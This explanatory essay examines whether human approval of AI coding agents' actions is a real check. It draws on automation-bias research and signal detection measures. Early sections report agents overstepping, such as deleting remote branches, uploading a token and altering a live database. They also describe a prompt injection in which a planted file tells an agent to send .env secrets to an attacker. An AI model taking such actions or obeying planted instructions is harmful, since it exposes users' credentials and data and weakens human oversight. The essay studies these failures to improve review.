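# Misuse, disuse and abuse of automation: when human approval of AI agents' actions stops being a real check

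## What is a person doing when they approve an AI agent's action?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps by running commands, editing files, browsing the web or sending messages. Some of those steps can do damage, so many agents ask a person for permission before certain actions. People grant nearly all of these requests, so their approval may no longer protect anyone. Psychologists and engineers faced a similar problem decades ago in cockpits and control rooms, where people supervised automatic systems. In 1997 two human-factors researchers, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, sorted the problems there into misuse (relying on automation too much), disuse (ignoring it or switching it off) and abuse (automating a job without regard for the people left to supervise it). Whether these categories fit a programmer who approves an agent's commands depends on what the programmer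 sees, what answers they can give, and what would count as answering well.

### Agents and tool calls

A language model on its own only produces text. To make an agent, developers wrap the model in an ordinary program that offers it tools, such as tools for running commands and editing files. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names the tool and gives its inputs. The program carries out the call and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next call. A request to fix one failing test can take dozens of these rounds.

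OpenAI explains that the model behind its coding agent, Codex, runs in the cloud, while the commands run on the developer's laptop with the developer's permissions. Without further limits, the agent can do whatever the developer can. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents in which the company's coding agent deleted branches from a remote code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to change a live database. Anthropic attributes these incidents to overeagerness, meaning that the model took a step the user had not intended while working on the user's problem. An agent can also misjudge how far an action reaches, for instance when it mistakes a shared resource for a test copy.

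Other harmful actions start with an attacker. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a web page, a file or the output of another tool. The model receives the planted text in the same stream as the user's request, and may follow it as if it came from the user. One of Anthropic's examples is a file that contains instructions to post the contents of `.env` to a web address "for validation". Programmers commonly keep passwords and keys in `.env`, so an agent that complies sends them to the attacker.

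### One request in a coding session

Suppose a programmer is using Claude Code in Manual mode, in which it must ask before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The programmer asks it to fix a broken function. The agent first lists and searches the project's files without asking, because Anthropic exempts a fixed set of read-only commands. It then proposes an edit, which the programmer allows, and next asks to run the project's tests.

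At this point the programmer sees an approval prompt, a request to allow or refuse one proposed action before the agent takes it. The prompt is titled "Bash command" (Bash is a program that runs typed commands) and shows the description "Run the test suite", the command `npm test`, and four options. "Yes" runs the command once. "No" blocks it. If the programmer adds a comment, the agent receives it as the reason and keeps working; otherwise the agent stops. "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *" runs the command and saves a rule. The asterisk stands for any text, so the rule covers later test commands with any additions, in every future session in that project. (Permission to edit files lapses when the session ends.) The last option hands further review to an automated action check, a separate model that allows or blocks actions in the programmer's place.

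`npm test` looks harmless and nearly always is, but the command alone doesn't show what will run. npm runs whatever commands the project's configuration file lists under "test", and the agent may have edited that file a minute earlier. The agent also writes the friendly description shown with the command. Anthropic removes these descriptions from the input to its automated check so that the agent's wording can't cause a bad decision, but the person approving the action still sees them.

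A programmer who wants to judge the request has to work out what the command will do and whether they asked for that. They know better than anyone else what they meant. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent prepared to delete branches on the remote server, when the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Whether that deletion is harmful depends on what the user meant, which nobody can tell from the command alone. But the programmer may know very little about what the command will do. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance for customers of Amazon's cloud-computing business, lists among its bad practices a request that shows the proposed action without the reasoning, the data behind it or the possible consequences, which in AWS's view makes review a formality.

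Pressing "Yes" therefore always authorises the action. The program goes ahead, and the person has, at least on paper, taken responsibility. Pressing "Yes" is also a check, but only if the person would have pressed "No" to a bad command. Rubber-stamping is authorising without checking, so that the approval hardly depends on what the person is approving.

AWS observes that a standing approval, such as "Don't ask again", shifts human judgment from each action to the moment of the grant. Someone who thinks hard once about a rule may do better than someone who half-reads the same prompt forty times, but that advantage depends on the rule being narrow. In Claude Code's syntax, `git log *` permits only commands that show a project's history, while `git *` permits every command of the version-control program git, including those that destroy work. AWS advises against unlimited grants of this kind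 because they remove human review from a whole class of operations.

### The forms of review now in use

Per-action approval used to be the default for new Claude Code users. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that from 14 August new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start with the automated check instead. It has since made that the default on every plan for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Users can still choose manual mode, which remains the default in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law.

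OpenAI reduces approval requests by running its Codex agent in a sandbox, a set of limits that the computer's operating system enforces. Under the defaults in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex can read and edit files and run commands in a version-controlled folder without asking. It needs approval to change files elsewhere or use the network. Those requests go to the user unless the user routes them to a reviewing model. The user can approve either one action or that type of action for the rest of the session.

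Agents used outside programming ask for approval in much the same way. On Amazon's platform for building agents, a developer can make the agent pause before it calls a particular function. The user then sees the function's name and inputs, and answers yes or no. Amazon recommends its stricter forms of approval for making payments, deleting data and sending messages to outsiders.

A person can also approve a plan. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent can read files and explore, but it doesn't edit the source code until the user accepts a written plan. The user can accept the plan and let the automated check review the agent's later actions, accept it and approve each edit by hand, or tell the agent to keep planning. They can also edit the plan in a text editor. If they choose the first option, the plan is the last thing they routinely review, so the agent carries out any step the plan left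 vague without asking them.

A person can also watch the agent and interrupt it. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 57% said they watch the agent's output and step in when needed. More intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%) than because it was about to run a risky or destructive command (34%). When a person only watches, the agent doesn't pause for approval, so they must notice a problem in time to stop it.

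The remaining form is review of finished work. Claude Code has a mode in which the agent edits files freely and the user afterwards reads the diff, a listing of the lines that changed. Reviewers can see the whole change and undo it with version control, but they don't see everything the agent did along the way. Wu and colleagues point out that a command can delete data, or a file read can expose a secret, without leaving any trace in the code. In their survey, 56% of developers inspected diffs but only 20% logged or audited the agent's actions. Many people combine several forms, and 63% required approval or warnings before risky actions. These percentages are a rough guide to what is common, because volunteers reported their own habits and Wu and colleagues did not design the sample to be representative.

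### Two numbers that define a real check

All these forms of review can be tested by measuring two rates. The catch rate is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer refused, and the false refusal rate is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer refused. Engineers who test automated checks often report a false-negative rate, which is one minus the catch rate, and a false-positive rate, which is the same as the false refusal rate.

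Neither number means much alone. A reviewer who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate and has also stopped all work. What makes review a check is the gap between the two, and a reviewer for whom they are equal adds nothing. To see why, call the base rate b: the share of all proposed actions that are in fact harmful. Write c for the catch rate and f for the false refusal rate. Among the actions that get through, the harmful share is

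b(1 − c) / [b(1 − c) + (1 − b)(1 − f)].

If c equals f, the factor (1 − c) cancels and the result is b, so the approved actions are as dangerous, on average, as the proposed ones. Such a reviewer prevents some harm, but only by blocking the same fraction of useful work. The user could get the same result by giving the agent less to do.

Psychologists measure the gap with the sensitivity index d' (pronounced "d-prime"):

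d' = z(catch rate) − z(false refusal rate).

The function z(p) gives the point on a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that has a proportion p of the area to its left. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.02) is about −2. The formula comes from signal detection theory, which assumes that every request gives the reviewer some impression of danger. Impressions from harmless requests form one bell curve, and impressions from harmful requests form another of the same width further up the scale. The reviewer refuses any request whose impression falls above a threshold. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is d'. When d' is 0, the curves coincide and the reviewer cannot tell the two kinds of request apart.

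In an invented example, an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful (a base rate of 1%). A careful reviewer refuses 8 of the harmful actions and 22 of the 990 harmless ones. The catch rate is 0.80 and the false refusal rate is 0.022, so d' = 0.84 − (−2.01) = 2.85. A second reviewer reads nothing and refuses 3% of actions at random. A third does the same but refuses 20%.

| Reviewer | Approval rate | Catch rate | False refusal rate | d' |
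|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 97% | 80% | 2.2% | 2.85 |
| Random, refuses 3% | 97% | 3% | 3% | 0 |
| Random, refuses 20% | 80% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Perfect | 99% | 100% | 0% | no finite value |

(The random reviewers' figures are averages over many runs. For the perfect reviewer the formula breaks down, because z has no finite value at 0 or 1.)

The careful reviewer and the first random one approve the same share of requests. The perfect reviewer approves more than either, because 99% of the actions deserve approval. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which is consistent with rubber-stamping but doesn't prove it. If 1% of actions are harmful, users with that approval rate could be catching anywhere from none to all of them, and the share of harmless actions they refuse would fall only from about 3% to 2%. A high approval rate is strong evidence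 of poor review only when harmful actions are common. If 5% of actions were harmful, a reviewer who approved 97% of all actions would have to approve at least two in every five harmful ones.

A high approval rate can also occur without human fatigue or boredom. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates OpenAI's automated reviewer with 10,000 agent actions, 720 of which would have interrupted the user. The reviewer approved 713 of those 720, or 99%, and refused 7. The approval rate doesn't show whether those seven refusals were correct.

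A good d' is not quite enough for safety. Suppose the careful reviewer can still tell good requests from bad just as well, but becomes much more reluctant to refuse and now turns down only about one harmless action in 10,000. With d' still at 2.85, the catch rate falls from 80% to about 20%. The reviewer can recognise danger but approves most dangerous actions anyway. This is a different failing from being unable to recognise danger, and it probably calls for a different remedy, so the catch rate and the rate of refusing harmless actions are both worth reporting alongside d'.

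Calculating either rate also requires knowing which actions were harmful, and a product's ordinary records contain only the users' answers. When harmful requests are rare, a user may go weeks without seeing one. Researchers who want to measure the catch rate must therefore either judge many real actions afterward or plant harmful requests among harmless ones and count how many of the planted requests users refuse.

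## What did Parasuraman and Riley mean by use, misuse, disuse and abuse?

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman of the Catholic University of America and Victor Riley of Honeywell's technology centre in Minneapolis reviewed accidents, experiments and theory from aviation, manufacturing, ground transport and medicine. They observed that most writing on automation dealt with the technology's sensors, software and performance, and they wrote instead about the people who had to work with it.

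Parasuraman and Riley defined automation as a machine doing work that a person used to do, and treated it as a matter of degree. A machine can take over a whole job, or it can suggest an action and leave the decision to someone else. A coding agent fits this definition, and one that stops for approval is partway along the scale, because it chooses the action and a person decides whether to allow it.

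### Use

Parasuraman and Riley's term "use" refers to an operator's own decision to switch automation on or off. Trust affects that decision mainly relative to self-confidence. Operators tend to hand over a task when they trust the machine more than their own skill, and they may keep relying on it after it has failed. Workload and perceived risk also affect the decision. So does what they called cognitive overhead, the effort of working out whether and how to use an aid, which can put people off one that would have helped them.

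What a given operator will do is hard to predict, even when these influences are known. Operators say they turn to automation when they are busy, yet when experimenters made a task harder, people often used automation no more than before. Two studies found no relationship between people's attitudes to automation and how much they relied on it.

People also differ greatly in how readily they use automation. John Lee and Neville Moray had participants run a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days. Participants could control each of three subsystems by hand or leave it to the machine, and one subsystem failed from time to time. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, report that some participants leaned towards manual control and others towards automation, and that they rarely changed their choice during a session, even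 after a failure. If programmers behave the same way, they may keep the approval setting they chose at the start even after seeing a good deal of evidence about how the agent performs.

### Misuse

Misuse is relying on automation too much, so that people miss its failures or follow its wrong advice. Parasuraman and Riley described two ways this happens. The operator may stop monitoring the machine properly, or may show automation bias, which is using the machine's output instead of looking for information. Automation bias leads people, including experts, to make omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the automation didn't flag it, and commission errors, in which they follow a wrong automated instruction although other evidence contradicts it.

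Parasuraman and Riley argue that operators monitor automation less well when they have other work to do, when the automation's reliability stays constant, and when its displays make changes in its state hard to notice. In flight-simulator experiments, people with other tasks missed many of the engine faults that the automation had failed to catch, while people with nothing else to do caught nearly all of them.

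In *Human Factors in Automation Design*, Lee and Seppelt describe the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. The ship lost its GPS signal, and the navigation system began estimating its position from speed and heading instead. The electronic chart continued to show the ship on its planned course. For more than 24 hours the crew followed the chart while the ship drifted miles off the route, and they failed to act on nearby boats, lights on the shore and a change in the colour of the water. The crew over-relied on the chart, but the chart also gave no sign that it was using poorer data.

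### Disuse

Disuse is ignoring, under-using or switching off automation. Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms were a common cause. A designer who wants an alarm to miss as little as possible sets its threshold low, so it goes off more often when nothing is wrong. If the danger is also rare, most alarms will be false even when the detector is good. As operators learn this from experience, they respond more slowly, stop responding, or disable the alarm.

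Parasuraman and Riley's cases include a 1987 railway collision in Maryland involving a Conrail train. Someone had muted the whistle meant to alert the crew to signals displayed in the cab. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, listed the muted whistle as a contributing factor. The main causes it named were that the engineer was impaired by marijuana and that the railways and their regulator had failed to put automatic safety backups on all trains. Muting the whistle removed one protection, but no one can know whether an impaired engineer would have responded to it.

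### Abuse

Abuse is automating a function without due regard for how this affects the human's job and performance. Designers and managers commit it, and operators face the consequences. Parasuraman and Riley objected to designers automating whatever they technically can and leaving the rest to the operator, which makes the operator's role a by-product of the automation.

They argued that automation built this way moves human error from the operator to the designer. Many aircraft have a sensor that detects weight on the wheels, so that the automation can block actions that are safe only on the ground. If the sensor fails after landing, the automation blocks the pilot from taking those actions even though they are now safe.

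Managers can also use automation to make decisions in their place. Parasuraman and Riley give the example of a Washington Metro collision in January 1996, which the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* describes in detail. Two months earlier, after an increase in flat spots on train wheels, managers had ended routine manual driving in all weather. The rails were slippery on the night of the accident. A train stopped slightly too far along the platform at one station, so it didn't receive the signal that should have limited it to 59 mph on the next stretch. The control system defaulted to its highest setting, which allowed 75 mph. The train ran past the platform at the final station and hit a parked train, and its operator died.

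The NTSB concluded that the control centre staff, who were responsible for running the trains from day to day, lacked the authority and procedures to do so. They hadn't recognised the danger, and even if they had, rigid rules requiring senior managers to approve some decisions would have stopped them from acting. The ban on manual driving also kept train operators from practising a skill they would need if the automation failed.

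Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse. An operator whose only job is to watch a machine that nearly always works has little to do and little reason to stay alert, which encourages over-reliance. If someone else sets an alarm without considering how rare the danger is, the operator will learn to ignore it. Parasuraman and Riley traced all three problems to designers, managers and operators making different assumptions about how people will use the automation.

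To address these causes, Parasuraman and Riley recommended that organisations teach operators to decide rationally when to rely on automation. They said designers should expect over-reliance and counter it with feedback that is hard to miss, providing more of it when the automation has more authority. Designers should also account for the base rate when setting alarm thresholds. Parasuraman and Riley suggested handing an automated task back to the operator for short periods, because people monitored it better afterwards. Above all, they wanted designers to start from people's responsibilities and strengths, and to keep the operator informed, involved and in charge.

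That last recommendation is the most debatable. Parasuraman and Riley would keep a person actively involved even where full automation could do the task better, because they think only a person can be responsible for safety. But after the Conrail collision, the NTSB wanted more automation because the person in charge had been unfit to drive. Someone can be held responsible for a job they aren't able to do, and the argument for human authority is weakest where the person is less reliable than the machine.

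### How later researchers refined the terms

"Over-reliance" only means something if there is a right amount to compare it with. Dzindolet and colleagues took this to be whatever a rational decision maker would choose. Disuse is then failing to rely on an aid when relying on it would bring the best results, and misuse is relying on it when ignoring it would be better.

Dzindolet and colleagues drew on experiments in which students saw about 200 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an American army base, each for three-quarters of a second. About half the slides contained a camouflaged soldier. In one experiment, a computer aid announced whether it had found a soldier before the student answered. Students made errors on 27% of the slides that the aid got wrong, which the researchers counted as misuse, and on 13% of the slides that it got right, which they counted as disuse. Misuse was more common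 whether the aid was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time.

The measure doesn't quite match their definition. Suppose a student working alone is right 75% of the time and the aid is right 90% of the time. If the student can't tell which of the aid's answers are wrong, the best policy is to follow it always. Yet the student would then get every slide wrong that the aid got wrong, and each of those errors would count as misuse. Similarly, if a reviewer approves one harmful action, that doesn't show they were checking too little, since even a sensible amount of checking will miss some.

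In related experiments, students gave their own answer before they saw the aid's. Afterwards they chose whether their own answers or the aid's would earn them cafeteria coupons. Even among students who had learned that the aid was far more accurate, 81% chose their own. Dzindolet and colleagues concluded that people lean towards misuse when the aid answers first and towards disuse when they have already given their own answer. They acknowledge that the evidence is indirect, because the students were also making different decisions, with one group judging slides and the other choosing whose answers would earn the coupons.

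Dzindolet and colleagues proposed three kinds of cause. People take a mental shortcut by adopting the machine's answer. They misjudge its ability or their own. Students who knew their aid was imperfect still expected a computer to make about 14 errors in 200 slides, and another person to make about 46. People also put in less effort when they feel the machine will do the work without them, especially when they are tired, bored or busy with other tasks.

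The framework's implications for high stakes are less clear. Dzindolet and colleagues suggested that soldiers in combat, where errors can kill, would be more prone to disuse than misuse. But they also predicted that larger rewards or penalties would have reduced the disuse in their experiments. They hadn't varied the stakes, so they couldn't say which effect was stronger, and an employer can't use their framework to predict whether threatening to punish careless approvals would improve judgment or just lead to more refusals.

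All this assumes that the operator weighs the machine against the alternative. A later book chapter, *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002), adds that operators may not recognise they have an alternative. For example, someone who presses "Yes" out of habit may never have considered reading the command.

In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See examined the trust behind these choices. They defined it as the attitude that a machine or person will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Too much trust tends to produce misuse, and too little tends to produce disuse.

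A person's overall trust in automation can be about right and still do little to help them judge a particular request. Lee and See therefore added resolution, which is how much trust changes when the automation's ability changes, and specificity, which is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A programmer who lets an agent run tests freely but reads every command that touches a remote server has functionally specific trust. A programmer who becomes more careful after the agent has read an unfamiliar web page, which might contain planted instructions, has trust that is specific in time. Approval works best with this kind of trust, because most requests should be approved quickly and the programmer has to notice the few that shouldn't.

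Lee and See also separated trust from behaviour. Someone may distrust a machine and rely on it anyway because they have no time to do anything else. A trusting disposition doesn't predict misuse in any simple way. In one experiment they cite, where the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. One explanation they offer is that trusting people adjust their trust better, though they say this needs more research. Hiring suspicious people might therefore not improve an organisation's approvals.

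Lee and Seppelt also distinguish reliance from compliance. Reliance is how much operators depend on automation to perform a function, and compliance is how much the automation changes their response to a situation. The distinction is helpful for approval prompts because they involve two pieces of automation, and a person can depend heavily on one while ignoring the other.

### Three explanations for an unread approval

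The agent is automation that does the work, and the approval prompt is a kind of alarm about the agent, meant to make a person stop and look. Suppose a programmer approves the agent's request to run `npm test` without reading it. In Lee and Seppelt's terms, the programmer has high reliance on the agent and low compliance with the prompt. Parasuraman and Riley's categories suggest three possible reasons.

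The programmer may be misusing the agent. It has done well all morning, so they rely on its proposal and reassuring description instead of checking. Misuse is also more likely because the agent always makes its suggestion before the programmer has formed a view, as the aid did when the Fort Sill students leaned towards misuse. If misuse is the problem, a lighter workload and evidence that is harder to overlook should help. For instance, the prompt could include a warning that the agent has just edited the file that determines what `npm test` runs.

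Or the programmer may be disusing the prompt. They might not trust the agent much, but they have stopped paying attention because hundreds of earlier prompts were about harmless actions. Approval prompts are especially prone to this. An ordinary alarm goes off when its sensor detects signs of danger, but a prompt in Claude Code's manual mode appears because of the type of action, whether or not anything looks wrong. The programmer can't ignore the prompt either, because the agent waits for an answer, and the quickest way to dismiss it is to approve. Choosing "Don't ask again" is much like muting the whistle in the train cab. If disuse is the problem, fewer false alarms should help. So might what Parasuraman and Riley called likelihood alarms, which indicate how probable the danger is.

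The third possibility is abuse by whoever set up the job. A manager might give one person the requests from a dozen agents and a deadline that leaves a few seconds for each. The reviewer might not understand the commands, or might know that refusing one will delay a release and annoy everybody. Like the Metro controllers, this person has responsibility without the means to exercise it. Clearer prompts won't give them time or authority, so the remedy is to redesign the job around what the reviewer is able to judge. Programmers can often judge whether a task is what they wanted done, but not what a command will do. A programmer working alone can be in a similar position if the product's designers chose the content and frequency of its approval prompts.

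The remedies can conflict. Extra evidence makes every prompt longer, and people who have stopped reading prompts will skip the evidence too. Showing fewer prompts reduces false alarms, but it gives someone who already relies too much on the agent fewer chances to notice a mistake. The choice of remedy therefore depends on which explanation is right, and experimenters could test this by planting harmful requests and changing one condition at a time. If reviewers catch a larger share of those requests when they have less other work, that suggests misuse. If they catch a larger share when they see fewer harmless prompts and their workload stays the same, that suggests disuse. If neither change helps much until reviewers also have the time and authority to refuse, the problem is the design of the job.

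In a real workplace the causes will be harder to separate. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, examines users, technical design and organisations as sources of automation bias, and one decision can affect all three. A manager who assigns more agents to the same reviewer increases both the workload and the number of harmless prompts, so abuse creates the conditions for both misuse and disuse.

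## What did experiments with pilots and plant operators find?

Most of the evidence for misuse comes from simulators, where experimenters can make the automation fail at a chosen moment and count how many people notice. In some experiments, the automation monitors equipment and silently misses a fault. In others, it gives instructions or diagnoses, a few of which are wrong. Wrong instructions more closely resemble a harmful request in an approval prompt, because the person has a specific proposal to accept or reject. The experiments on missed faults are more like watching an agent work and stepping in when needed.

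### Missing the automation's failures

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) ran two experiments with 40 people, who spent four half-hour sessions at a flight simulation on a desktop computer. Participants kept the aircraft on target and managed its fuel by hand, while the automation detected system malfunctions. They were supposed to catch any malfunction it missed. For some participants, the automation caught the same share of malfunctions throughout, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

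People caught 33% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when it varied. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When monitoring was their only task, they caught nearly all the failures, whether or not the reliability varied. So people could recognise a malfunction when they looked for one, but they stopped looking when they had other work and the automation's reliability was constant. Parasuraman and Riley later warned about both conditions, and programmers who supervise coding agents often work under both.

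Parasuraman and colleagues called this complacency, meaning that people checked the automation less than the situation required. But missing a failure doesn't prove complacency, and Neville Moray has argued that rarely checking a reliable system can be the best policy.

The automation in these sessions also failed far more often than real equipment does. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) made the automation fail only once in a half-hour session. Most people caught the failure when monitoring was their only task, but only about half caught it when they also had the other flight tasks. Fewer people caught it when it happened in the last ten minutes than in the first ten.

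People with other tasks may have missed failures because they were looking at another part of the screen. Duley, Westerman and colleagues (1997), in *Effects of Display Superimposition on Monitoring of Automation*, tested this by laying the automated gauges over the display that participants were already using to steer. Participants still missed failures. Moving a warning to where someone is looking may therefore do little if their attention is on something else.

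In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments and found complacency in experts as well as novices. They concluded that practice alone doesn't overcome it. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005), Metzger and Parasuraman gave experienced air traffic controllers an aid that warned of aircraft on conflicting paths. The controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload while the aid worked. But when it missed a conflict, they were less likely to detect that conflict than when they worked without the aid.

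Not every experiment found this pattern. *A comparison of detection efficiency on an air traffic control monitoring task* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1989) compared people with and without a similar aid. The aid failed twice, early and late in a two-hour session. People with the aid responded more slowly to the first failure, but as quickly as people without it to the second. If complacency simply builds up over time, the later failure should have been harder to catch. The results may differ partly because monitoring was the participants' main job. Parasuraman and colleagues also found no problem when people had nothing else to do. The early failure may also have made participants more alert.

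### Following wrong instructions

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes five studies of omission errors (missing problems) and commission errors (following wrong instructions). In the first, 80 students flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes each. They tracked a moving target with a joystick and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed a marker on a map or when a gauge went into the red. Half also had an aid that announced these events and told them which button to press.

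The eight flights included 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Skitka told the students who had the aid that it could make both kinds of mistake but that the gauges and the map were always right, so anyone who checked them would have known what to do.

The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those without it. (The text of the report gives the aided students 65% accuracy on these events, but its averages work out at 59%.) The aided students also followed, on average, 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one followed none, and almost a quarter followed all six.

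Even so, they did better overall. The table gives the average number of events each group handled correctly. Some of the figures are differences between two of Skitka's averages.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 that the aid didn't announce | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 on which the aid was wrong | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

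Students with the aid got about 11 more events right where it worked and about 6 fewer right where it failed. That is a net gain if every event matters equally. But if a mistake on one of the twelve events where the aid failed had been more than about 1.8 times as harmful as a mistake on an ordinary one, the students would have been better off without it. When a person approves an agent's actions, the harm from different mistakes usually varies far more than that. Refusing a harmless test run wastes a minute, while approving the wrong upload can expose a company's passwords.

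These students could tell good instructions from bad to some degree, so they weren't quite rubber-stamping, but they still acted on most of the bad ones. They handled about 94% of the events correctly when the instruction was right, and followed about 65% of the wrong instructions. If every mishandled correct instruction counts as a false refusal, they had a catch rate of 35% and a false refusal rate of about 6%, which gives a d' of roughly 1.2.

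On average, the students guessed that the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. So they relied on it too much while underestimating how good it was. Those who made the most errors of both kinds tended to say that the aid made them more accurate and let them "off-load responsibility" for the tasks. Those who thought it gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors. The students answered after the flights, so their answers may partly reflect how the flights had gone.

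Airline pilots have made the same mistakes. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested pilots of modern computerised aircraft in a simulator. When a false warning reported an engine fire, pilots shut the engine down although the other instruments showed nothing wrong with it. Some later remembered other signs of fire that the simulator had never displayed. Telling pilots in advance that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

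*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots had to respond to ice on either the wings or the tail. One aid identified where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. Pilots made more correct decisions with either aid than without one when the aid was right, and fewer when it was wrong, even though they could feel from the aircraft's movement that something didn't fit. Wrong advice did more damage when it included a recommended action, as approval prompts always do.

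### A second person, an order to check and a label

Skitka's next study tested remedies that many managers would try first. It used the same simulation with 144 students, half as many flights and an aid that again made six mistakes of each kind. Of the students, 48 worked alone and the rest worked in pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons, and both were responsible for monitoring. Some crews learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map, and others learned that they had to. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half the crews, the word "Verify" appeared on the screen with every instruction.

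Adding a second person, ordering crews to check, and labelling the screen made no significant difference to either kind of error. Only teaching people about the errors had an effect, and only on commission errors. Crews with that training followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.31 for crews ordered to check and 3.84 for crews with ordinary training.

With 48 crews of each size, the study could have missed a small benefit from a second person. The second student also had 75 multiplication problems to work on, in place of a co-pilot's other duties, so the study didn't test a colleague with no other work, though such colleagues are rare in real workplaces. Skitka also cites evidence that people put in less effort when they share a task. In one experiment, groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people did alone when spotting brief flashes on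 a screen. A parallel NASA study found that pairs of professional pilots made the same errors as the students, but it had no solo pilots for comparison.

The label's failure is easier to understand, because "Verify" appeared beside both right and wrong instructions and so didn't help people decide which ones to check. An approval prompt that appears for every command has the same weakness.

Training may have helped with commission errors because a wrong instruction gives people an occasion to remember what they learned, while an unannounced event does not. Approval prompts also provide that occasion, which is a reason to expect some benefit from training reviewers. But the trained crews still followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions.

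### Do people fail to look, or look and fail to see?

A person with a correct gauge in plain view may still follow a computer's wrong instruction for at least two reasons. They may never check the gauge, or they may check it and decide to believe the computer. Designers should put the evidence in front of people who don't check, but more evidence won't help much if people see it and discount it.

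Skitka tried to separate these explanations by giving students both pieces of information in writing. In one scenario, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engine aircraft when they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, but the gauges indicated that engine 2 was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the problem, which varied how reliable the computer and the gauges were and how far away the nearest airport was.

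Participants mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01. Two similar studies, one about a possible engine fault in a car and the other about a nuclear reactor that might be overheating, gave averages of −0.01 and 0.04. Skitka concluded that the students in the flight simulator had made commission errors because they hadn't looked at the gauges, rather than because they had seen the readings and dismissed them.

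The scenarios are good evidence that people have no general preference for computers over gauges. They're weaker evidence about what happens in a cockpit, because the students had no other task and had just read exactly how reliable each source was. Someone who weighs the evidence sensibly under those conditions might still dismiss a conflicting reading when busy. The averages also hide differences between people. In the aircraft scenario, the scores clustered on either side of zero, with some students favouring the computer and others the gauges.

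In the car and reactor scenarios, one source indicated a problem and the other indicated that all was well. People tended to follow the source that called for action, whether it was the computer or the gauges. In the reactor scenario, the average was 0.36 when the computer called for a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did. The tendency was stronger when failing to shut down could release radioactivity. In the car scenario, it disappeared when stopping meant pulling over in a dangerous part of town. Some commission errors may therefore come from wanting to act on a reported problem, regardless of its source. It's hard to know which way this would push people responding to approval prompts, because approving makes something happen but refusing is the way to intervene.

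Manzey and colleagues examined the same question by recording what people looked at before they decided. At the Berlin Institute of Technology, 56 engineering students ran a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, they had to identify which of nine possible faults had occurred, order the right repair and keep the system stable until the repair was finished. Before the experiment, they trained in a four-and-a-half-hour session and passed a test.

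A quarter of the students worked without help. The others had one of three aids that diagnosed the fault. The simplest did only that, and another also listed what to do. The most advanced carried out the whole repair once the student had confirmed its diagnosis and plan, so it was the closest of the three to an agent with an approval prompt. The students with an aid knew it wasn't perfect, and the experimenters had warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

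To check a diagnosis, a student had to click on particular readings, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. Manzey and colleagues had worked out in advance which readings were needed to check for each fault, so they could compare these with the readings students opened instead of inferring carelessness from a bad result.

By this measure the students were careful, opening about 93% of the necessary readings. They gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, which saved effort without making their diagnoses worse. They skipped more checks when checking was laborious. The hardest faults required them to adjust the system and see how it responded, and users of the most advanced aid often skipped the adjustment.

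After 18 correct diagnoses, each aid gave a wrong one. Of the 42 students who had an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 who worked without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly. The most advanced aid misled 36% of its users, no worse than the 43% and 50% for the two simpler aids, but with only 14 people in each group, those differences mean little.

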